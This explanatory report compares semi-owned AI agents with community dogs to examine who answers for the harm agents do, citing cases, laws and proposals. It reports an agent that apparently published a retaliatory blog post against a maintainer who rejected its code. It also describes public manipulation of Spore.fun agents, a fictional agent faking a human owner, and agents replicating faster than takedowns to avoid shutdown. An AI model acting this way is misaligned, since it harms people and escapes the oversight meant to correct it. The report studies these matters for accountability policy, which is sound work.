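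The operator denied asking for the blog post or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported that people were objecting, the operator apparently told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post went up. The operator has since apologised to Shambaugh, and the GitHub account is no longer active.

Much of this account comes only from the operator, although Shambaugh said he believed that the agent had probably written the post unprompted. If so, the operator could have stopped the agent at any time but did not watch it closely enough to see the need, and would have been much like an owner who opens the gate every morning and does not ask where the dog goes. A bite victim can often find a dog's owner by asking the neighbours, but Shambaugh had no neighbours to ask, and an anonymous apology still left him with no one to hold responsible.

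The crabby-rathbun agent was not semi-owned, because one person set it up and kept it going. It did depend on models from several providers, which the operator used so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

### Which software projects had rules for agents

Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the AI rules of six open-source projects and foundations and looked at whether each dealt with agents that act without a human approving their contributions.

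| Project or foundation | What its rules covered |
|---|---|
| matplotlib | Banned agents from submitting code or commenting, and threatened to ban or report offenders |
| LLVM (tools for building programming languages) | Banned agents from acting alone, and required a human author who could answer reviewers' questions |
| SymPy (software for algebra) | Covered people who use AI tools, but not agents acting alone |
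| OpenInfra, Apache and Linux foundations | Had guidance on AI-made code, but nothing on agents acting alone |

The same account also submitted code to SymPy in February, weeks after SymPy had adopted its first AI policy. Contributors recognised the account, and the project rejected the code. They also noticed that the policy assumed a human was in charge. A message on the project's mailing list read, "In the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita, one of the paper's two authors, proposed an amendment. SymPy closed the proposal in March without adopting it, and the question was still open on 7 May.

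Matplotlib's rule gave Shambaugh clear grounds to close the proposal, but the attack came after the maintainers had enforced it. A project can ban only an account, and it has no power over a blog on another website or a person whose name it doesn't know. Manita and Amari found nothing in the six sets of rules that dealt with this kind of retaliation. They warn that their direct evidence on agents acting alone comes almost entirely from this one case.

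Nobody has counted how many agents run without anyone watching. Manita and Amari cite a security company that found more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, but an exposed agent may still have an attentive operator. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and about 90,700 (12%) were active over three weeks. But the inactive agents may have been switched off or running elsewhere, and the active ones may have had operators reading every post.

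### Who kept the Spore.fun agents running

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to have a crowd pay for agents that no individual directs. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network, which rents out computing power, launched it in December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the agents on X and in public financial records from January to April 2025, and interviewed two core developers.

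Each agent began by issuing a digital token, which people could buy and sell on an open market. Money from early buyers went into a fund that the agent controlled and used to rent computing. If its tokens reached a total market value of $500,000, the agent could create "children", new agents with slightly altered settings. If it missed that target within a set time, such as 14 days, it was meant to shut itself down and pass any remaining money to a common fund.

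The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original was still running. Its tokens had a total market value of $1.1 million (their price multiplied by their number), but its wallet held only $114,072. Qu and colleagues cite one recent model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, the wallet could pay for 13 years if its holdings kept their value.

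So the token buyers' money kept the agents running, although most buyers were probably just hoping to sell at a profit. A buyer could later sell the token, but this took no money out of the agent's fund. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), token holders could also vote on the characteristics and purpose of an agent's children.

Each agent created and held its own passwords inside a sealed part of a computer chip, which kept people from reading them or interfering with the program as it ran. Hu and Rong write that no human directly controlled an agent's behaviour once it had started.

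The developers still kept much of the power. They could end any agent at will with a "kill switch". They also rewrote the launch procedure twice after automated traders began buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, which ruined the launch for everyone else. X could also limit or suspend the agents' accounts, which were their main way of reaching buyers.

| Who | What they contributed | What they could do to an agent |
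|---|---|---|
| Token buyers | Money | Sell their tokens, or vote on the design of its children |
| Developers | The program, the rules and later repairs | Shut it down |
| Phala's network of machines | Computing, for rent | Hu and Rong do not describe a separate power to stop it |
| X | Accounts and an audience | Limit or suspend its account |
| Other users of X | Replies, which the agents stored and drew on | Change what it posted |

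The last row matters because agents need instructions, and at Spore.fun strangers supplied some of them. Hostile users found that an agent would start using an insult if they repeated it often enough. Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. After about two weeks of different conversations, Adam was posting against human involvement in the design of its children, while Eve was posting in favour of it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to their stored conversations and to chance, not to any intention.

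Hu and Rong ask who is responsible when an agent or its descendants cause losses to people who trade their tokens. They name the developers, the agent and the traders as candidates but do not choose among them. The developers seem the strongest candidate, because they wrote the rules and could shut the agents down. Spore.fun resembles a community dog in that it is unclear who should pay for the harm, but a small group of people could stop its agents, which is not true of most community dogs.

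Truth Terminal is another agent with outside money behind it. The New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey created it in 2024 (QOSHE, *The AI bot that became a real-life millionaire*, 2025), and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Sources differ on who made the token that brought it most of its wealth. Hu and Rong write that the agent issued the token. Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes a token created in response to the agent's posts, and *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human* says that users launched it. It seems more likely that someone other than the agent created the token, as the interview with Ayrey supports that version.

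Strangers provided most of the money in both cases, but Truth Terminal has a known maker, and a non-profit called Truth Collective now exists to manage its assets. That makes it more like a street dog that a charity has taken on than one that nobody claims.

Thousands of agents with tokens or wallets have appeared on public listing sites, according to Hu and Rong. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them depend on a crowd of buyers, or how many have a developer who can stop them. A clear case of a semi-owned agent would be one that an online group paid for and hosted together, with no developer able to stop it and no member willing to take responsibility for it, but no well-documented example exists.

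### Agents whose operators have died, left or lost access

An agent with its own money could outlast its operator. Hu and Fangting (2026) call such agents "feralized" in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. They consider agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep copies of and no single company can switch off. The operator normally provides funds and computing, sets the agent's objective and answers for the consequences. The agent loses its operator if that person dies or loses the keys that control it, or if the operator is an online group whose members stop taking part.

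The blockchain does not record the loss, so the agent carries on as before. Hu and Fangting say that it cannot die but "can only go bankrupt". It stops when it cannot pay for its next transaction and starts again when anyone tops up its account, even decades later. The person who tops it up need not know who built the agent or what it does. The payment is like feeding a free-roaming dog, since it can keep the agent going without giving the payer any control over it.

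The claim about revival is probably too strong for most of today's agents. A blockchain can preserve an agent's program and its balance, but the agent also needs a model, a machine and usually some ordinary accounts. Hu and Fangting mention that companies retire models and businesses around a blockchain could refuse to deal with an agent. If X had suspended a Spore.fun agent's account, a new deposit would not have restored it.

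Hu and Fangting also predict that an agent without an operator will drift from its original purpose, because nobody is there to notice or correct it, until it does only what brings in money. Their evidence is how the Spore.fun agents diverged. This shows that agents can change quickly through contact with the public, but not what happens after an operator has gone, because the developers were still present.

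Feral dogs avoid people, but a "feralized" agent would have to keep dealing with them to earn the money it needs to keep running, so the two terms don't mean quite the same thing. Such an agent would be more like an unowned dog at a market, or like a community dog if several people regularly topped up its account.

Much of the paper is deliberate fiction. It centres on a made-up technical standard, ERC-42424, dated February 2035, which Hu and Fangting present on a website that imitates a real register of such standards. The standard would require every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. In the story, an agent eventually gets around this by supplying a fake human owner.

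Hu and Fangting also do not document a real agent that has lost its operator. The closest recorded case is tee_hee_he, an agent listed in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026). Its developers were deliberately locked out of its X and digital wallet passwords during the experiment, with a timed release so that they could recover access. They could not act as the agent in that period, but everyone knew who they were. Nobody has counted agents whose operators have vanished, if any exist, and an outsider would find it hard to tell one from an agent whose operator is merely silent.

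### What *Self-Sovereign Agent* says about accountability

Qu and colleagues discuss a more extreme possibility, an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs and keeps running without human involvement. In April 2026 they wrote that no fully self-sufficient agent existed yet, mainly because agents could not reliably earn more than they cost to run. They expected running costs to fall and models to improve, so this obstacle may already be smaller.

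Present law does not treat AI software as capable of being responsible for its acts. Courts look instead to the people who developed, deployed or operated it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit against the developers of a chatbot over a teenager's suicide to go ahead. This approach works while there is a developer to sue and a clear link between what they built and the harm. Qu and colleagues argue that the link weakens as an agent changes its methods or creates further agents, until its behaviour bears little relation to the original design.

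One possible response is to give an AI agent kept running by many people a limited legal identity, somewhat like a company's. A court could then fine it, order it to stop something or require it to carry insurance, without granting it the rights of a person. This would give victims something with assets to claim against. But people might set up an agent to do harm and use its legal identity to avoid liability themselves.

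Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds, while keeping some liability for anyone who "materially" enables or benefits from its deployment. They do not say how large a contribution must be to count as material. Spore.fun's developers would almost certainly qualify. A person who bought ten dollars' worth of tokens and sold them the next day might have benefited, but could not have stopped the agent or known what it would do.

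## Whether semi-owned AI agents leave the same gap

The agents described so far do not show whether an agent that many people pay for would leave a victim without recourse, as a community dog can. The argument that it would depends on the first three premises below. The argument for closing that gap with remedies tried on dogs also depends on the last.

1. When the people who sustain something do not claim it, the harm it does may leave nobody to answer for it.
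2. Some people sustain AI agents without claiming them.
3. Existing law and infrastructure do not already supply somebody to answer for those agents.
4. Remedies that authorities have tried with dogs would also work for agents.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of community dogs with AI agents. Hu and Fangting come closest. They compare feral animals with agents that have lost their operators, and look for remedies in wildlife law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), by Joshua Krook, suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971, which covers harm done by animals that escape their keepers. Neither work discusses animals that several people feed.

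### Harm with nobody to answer for it

Community dogs support the first premise, as long as it is worded with "may". Bite victims in Punjab and Haryana have a stronger legal claim than those in most other Indian states, although caregivers behave in much the same way in all of them. The gap therefore comes from the law as much as from the caregivers, and a court or legislature can close it without persuading anyone to accept ownership of a dog.

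Hu and Fangting write that owners answer for harm by owned animals, while harm by feral ones is "nobody's, absorbed by the commons". That is too simple for dogs, because in Italy a victim who can prove fault can recover damages from the public body in charge of strays.

Stopping the harm and paying for it are also separate tasks. A municipality can catch a dog that bites someone and still owe the victim nothing. Similarly, a company may be able to stop an AI agent even though nobody has a duty to pay for the harm it caused.

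### Whether anyone sustains an agent this way

This premise is weak as a description of the present. Neither the Spore.fun agents nor crabby-rathbun fits it fully, and nobody has documented a clear case of a semi-owned agent.

People who aren't criminals or spammers could easily set up a semi-owned agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that people come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute. They could keep using it after its owner is gone. The agent might work well for years and then do harm because it or the world around it had changed.

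If agents become cheaper to run, groups might share them less often. Running an agent at a dollar an hour costs about $730 a month, which few hobbyists would pay alone but 146 people could cover at $5 each. At ten cents an hour, one enthusiast could pay the whole $73. Cheaper models might therefore also lead to more agents that one person starts and forgets, which are closer to abandoned dogs than to community dogs.

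### The provider and the operator

The best reason to doubt that there is a gap is that most agents, unlike street dogs, have a provider and an operator behind them. The provider can cut off the model or the machine, and the operator has usually left a name, a payment card or an internet connection that a court can trace. Leibo and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that the models underneath agents are expensive to train and come from a small number of identifiable companies.

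This objection holds for most agents. Even an anonymous operator may still be identified, because a court can order a provider to disclose who paid for an account. But that takes time and money, and it is harder when the operator has spread the agent's work over several providers, as crabby-rathbun's operator did. Cutting off the service also doesn't help anyone the agent has already harmed.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

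The European Union's AI Act sets duties for both providers and deployers of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that only rents out a server is not a provider. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in "a personal non-professional activity".

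The main duties on deployers concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

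An agent that posts on social media or repairs open-source code would normally not be high-risk, so these duties would not apply to its operator even then. Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also exempts individuals from deployers' obligations if their use is "purely personal". The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences too, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or its transparency rules.

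A group of hobbyists that shares an agent fits these definitions badly. Each member may count as a private individual, and no member uses the agent under their own authority. The group might count as a "body", but only if it is organised enough to have authority of its own. If the agent trades or sells services, the personal-use exclusion probably fails, but it is still unclear who the deployer is. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the personal-use exclusion and the degree of control that makes someone a provider both need careful interpretation. Manita and Amari add that the division between provider and deployer does not help when the "deployer" is itself an agent with no legal standing.

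Even a clear answer would help victims only indirectly, because the Act lets authorities supervise and fine companies, but a person who has lost money still has to sue under national law.

### Singapore's framework

On 22 January 2026, Singapore announced its framework for AI agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and dates from June. It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and its basic rule is that these organisations, and the people who oversee the agents, remain accountable for what the agents do.

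IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that others can verify, that the organisation keep a central list of its agents, and that each identity be tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". This should work well inside a company, where the department remains if the employee who set up an agent resigns. A loose group of users has no departments and probably no list. Tying an agent to a supervising agent also doesn't settle who is responsible, because somebody then has to answer for the supervising agent.

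The crabby-rathbun case shows why it matters that an agent can be traced to a person. IMDA advises people who deploy OpenClaw, the program behind that agent, to keep it off their main devices and give it dedicated accounts. The operator did both. These precautions protected the operator's data, but because the accounts weren't linked to a named person, they also made the operator harder to find. The operator ignored IMDA's advice to make every action attributable and not to leave the agent unsupervised for long.

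### Where these rules run out

Three kinds of case remain. In the first, a single operator exists but nobody can identify them with reasonable effort. That gap closes once someone finds the operator, much as a neighbour who recognises a loose guard dog can say whose it is.

In another case, the agent does not depend on any one provider. Qu and colleagues describe how this could happen in stages. An agent that earns enough to cover its costs but runs on one company's machine is still easy to stop, because the company can switch the machine off however much money the agent has. It becomes hard to stop once it can rent new machines and copy itself to them faster than providers and authorities take the copies down. If they remove five copies a week and the agent starts six, it keeps running. No agent had reached that stage by April 2026.

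The remaining case most resembles that of a community dog. Everyone involved may be easy to find, but there are hundreds of them, and none has agreed to take responsibility for the agent.

### Four hundred people and a loss of $50,000

Suppose 400 people each pay $5 a month to keep a shared agent running, for a monthly budget of $2,000. One member holds the passwords that let someone change or stop the agent. While trying to repair a small firm's website, the agent wipes the firm's order records, and the firm loses $50,000. A court or legislature could choose among four rules.

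| Who pays | What a member could lose | What the firm could collect | Likely effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member, in equal shares | $125 | $50,000, if it can find and pursue all 400 | Most members stay, and some hide their names |
| Any one member, for the whole sum | $50,000 | $50,000, if it finds one member who can pay | Members with savings leave first |
| Only the person who holds the keys | $50,000 for that person, nothing for the others | Whatever that person owns | Nobody wants the keys |
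| Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | The group carries on as before |

Equal shares look mild, at $125 or 25 months of payments each, but they would be hard to collect. Few firms would bring 400 claims for $125 each, because each claim could cost more than it recovers. If the firm could identify only 100 members, it would get at most $12,500. Equal shares therefore work only if somebody collects on the firm's behalf, such as the company that processes the monthly payments.

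Making any one member liable for the full loss would spare the firm from collecting from all 400, but it would create a worse problem for the members. The member who pays could claim $125 from each of the other 399, but would then have the same difficulty collecting it. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing such a loss. If the firm chose whom to sue at random, each member would have a 1 in 8,000 chance per year of owing $50,000. The average cost would be $6.25 a year, the same as under equal shares, but the member sued could lose their savings. In practice, the firm would sue someone with a house, so members with houses would leave and those not worth suing would stay.

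American law already has a version of this rule for business partners. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a federal court in California ruled in 2023 that people who had lost money could sue holders of a cryptocurrency project's voting tokens as partners, each potentially liable for all the project's debts. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed. Because the project was a business, hobbyists who share an agent for no profit might be treated differently.

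Making only the keyholder liable best matches who controls the agent. The keyholder can stop it in a minute. A member who stops paying cuts its budget by only 0.25%, and if the agent costs $730 a month to run, 254 members could leave before it ran short of money. But at a 5% yearly risk, the keyholder would face an expected cost of $2,500 a year for a task that probably earns them nothing. The cheapest way to avoid that liability would be to delete the keys, leaving the group with an agent that nobody could stop.

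The rule must therefore also keep whoever gives up the keys liable until somebody else accepts them. Under England's Animals Act, a person who stops owning or possessing an animal similarly remains its keeper until someone else becomes its keeper, so an owner cannot escape liability by abandoning a dog.

If nobody is liable, the firm bears the whole loss. The members have no financial reason to ask what the agent is doing, and someone who sets up a badly tested agent pays no more than someone who tests it carefully. A resident who feeds street dogs at an agreed spot in India is in roughly the same position, except that an Indian municipality has duties towards the dogs, while nobody has any towards this agent.

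The best of these options is probably to make the keyholder liable and require insurance, which the members would pay for. At a 5% yearly risk, the expected loss is $2,500 a year. If an insurer charged twice that, each member would pay $12.50 more a year, which would raise the monthly payment from $5 to about $6. If the risk were 50%, the payment would rise to more than $15 and many members would leave, which is the right result for an agent that dangerous. The weak point is the risk estimate, because insurers have little data on losses from shared agents.

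### A registered caregiver

India's Supreme Court requires campus groups that feed dogs to accept liability by affidavit. The nearest proposal for agents would require every agent to have a named human or corporate sponsor, which Leibo and colleagues judge insufficient. A sponsor could be an owner, who may change, sell or destroy the agent, or a guardian, who must manage its affairs and represent it in law. Either way, the sponsor could die, disappear or hide behind a shell company, and an owner could argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did.

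These objections show that naming a sponsor once is not enough. They are weaker if the sponsor has to renew the registration every year, as drivers renew their insurance. If a sponsor died, the registration would lapse within twelve months and providers could stop serving the agent. Making sponsors liable even for harm they could not have foreseen would answer the other objection.

The dog evidence suggests that a register of AI agents would miss many of them, as the official counts in Ilocos Norte seem to have missed most owned dogs. The operators who signed up would probably be the careful ones, just as the affidavit rule mainly affects organised groups.

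An agent register has one advantage over a dog register, though, because a dog can eat without a licence, while an agent needs services every day and a provider could refuse to run an unregistered one. Leibo and colleagues suggest making a registration certificate a condition of doing business. They also propose that agents carry registered capital or insurance, and compare this to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner let a slave trade with and that capped the owner's liability. For the group of 400, such a fund would have to hold $50,000 to cover the firm's loss, which is more than two years of payments.

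Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a stricter rule for some agents. Under the Animals Act, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the harm it causes, without proof of fault. Krook suggests treating an agent as dangerous if it has known criminal features, lacks safeguards, or uses an open-source model that nobody has tested for misuse. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of such an agent would be liable for the harm it caused. Krook concedes that this would not cover an agent that had never misbehaved before. The same problem arises with dogs. The Act does not treat them as a dangerous species, so a victim usually has to show that the keeper knew about the trait that led to the injury.

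### A public body as default owner

Italian law puts a public body in charge of dogs that nobody owns. Hu and Fangting's fictional standard for agents has a similar last resort. If an agent's owner dies and no heir claims it, registered humans vote on a new steward, and if too few people vote, the agent passes to a collectively managed common pool. Hu and Fangting do not say whether an heir may refuse an agent, or what happens to an agent that nobody will accept.

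India's record with sterilisation suggests that any such body would struggle without enough money. A municipality can send a van to any street in its territory, but a publicly owned agent may run on a machine in another country. The public body would also need the agent's keys. Without them, it would pay for harm it could not prevent, and operators would have a free way to get rid of agents they no longer wanted to answer for.

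Leibo and colleagues prefer to target the agent itself, and they base this on how courts treat ships. When a ship does damage and its owner is far away or hidden, a court can arrest the ship and, if the owner does not come forward to pay, sell it. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or the registration that would let it do business. Dogs provide no evidence on this, because a dog owns nothing a court could seize.

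The comparison with ships works only if the agent has assets worth seizing. A ship is valuable and eventually has to enter a port. The last surviving Spore.fun agent held enough to cover the firm's loss twice. The agent shared by the 400 takes in $2,000 a month and spends much of it, so a court that seized its account would find too little to pay the firm.

### Identification marks

An ear notch shows that somebody has sterilised a dog, but not who did it. Similarly, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that watching an agent, rating its reputation or restricting its actions does not give an injured person anyone to sue. To sue, the person needs a reliable way to trace the harmful act to the agent, and the agent to a definite legal person.

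They describe a national system in China built to provide that path, with a public launch scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. A person proves their identity once and then links each of their agents to it. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center, a separate government agency, holds the link to the agents but not the person's name. Platforms and customers see neither the name nor the link, and an authority that wants to trace an agent has to compel both agencies. He and colleagues admit that no technical barrier prevents a state from doing this improperly.

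Such a system would have identified crabby-rathbun's operator if the websites the agent used had required the credential. In the Chinese design, services that do not need accountability may accept agents without one. The system would help less with the group of 400. As He and colleagues warn, real people can act as straw principals, lending their names to agents that others control. A group that had to register one person would have good reason to choose a member with nothing to lose.

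Identifying marks also go missing, as collars and vaccination cards did in Bali. An agent's credential should go missing less often, because services can check it each time the agent acts. Every compliant service could refuse an agent without one, whereas people still feed a dog that has lost its collar.

Unlike a dog, an agent can be copied by anyone who holds its files, so a register may list one agent while fifty are running, and catching one leaves forty-nine at large. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that drops its record and returns under a new identity to a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. They suggest requiring a deposit for each identity and putting new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation.

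### Cutting off the supply

A rule that providers must refuse service to certain agents is like a ban on feeding dogs. Leibo and colleagues imagine model companies checking a list of sanctioned agents before answering a request, and penalties for other agents that deal with those on the list. They compare the result to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. Hu and Fangting expect the same approach to be the main defence against agents on a blockchain, where no authority can delete the program. Websites could remove the agent from their listings, and companies that issue digital currency could freeze its money.

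The dog evidence cannot show how well this would work, because the 2019 review of dog management included no test of a feeding ban. It does suggest that rubbish would weaken a ban, since dogs can eat it even though nobody supplies it on purpose. A model that anyone can download and run is the equivalent for agents, because its developer cannot withdraw it. But somebody still has to provide a machine to run it, and a member of the group of 400 could do so at home.

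Qu and colleagues conclude that central control would affect how common self-supporting agents are, but not whether they exist. Making them less common may be enough. Nobody expects dog control to reach every dog, and a measure that stopped nine agents in ten would be a large success. It would also end any useful work those agents were doing. An agent shut out of lawful services might turn to unlawful ones, though Qu and colleagues think this could happen anyway if crime paid better.

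### Removal

Shutting an agent down is easier than killing a dog if the provider cooperates, and it is usually reversible. But a blanket shutdown could go wrong as mass killing did on Flores and Bali, where owners moved their dogs out of reach and replaced dead ones with unvaccinated puppies. Agents with registered keyholders would be the easiest to find and would be shut down first. If the 400 members still wanted what their agent did, they could start another from a saved copy the same day, and they might not register the new one.

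Other parts of the evidence on killing dogs do not apply to agents. The loss of a vaccinated dog leaves the dogs around it more exposed to infection, but a well-supervised agent does not protect anybody from a badly supervised one. A killed dog also leaves food for other dogs. A closed agent leaves no food, although it does leave customers for other agents.

The more promising lesson comes from the programmes that return dogs to the street. Authorities that caught a semi-owned agent could make the group name a keyholder, buy insurance and cap the agent's spending, and then let it continue. The members would keep their agent, so they would have little reason to start a hidden one. Nobody has tried this with agents, and for dogs the evidence that a returned animal keeps newcomers away is weak. This approach would suit only groups that want to run their agent lawfully. If the members built it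 to defraud people, the authorities should shut it down and pursue the members.
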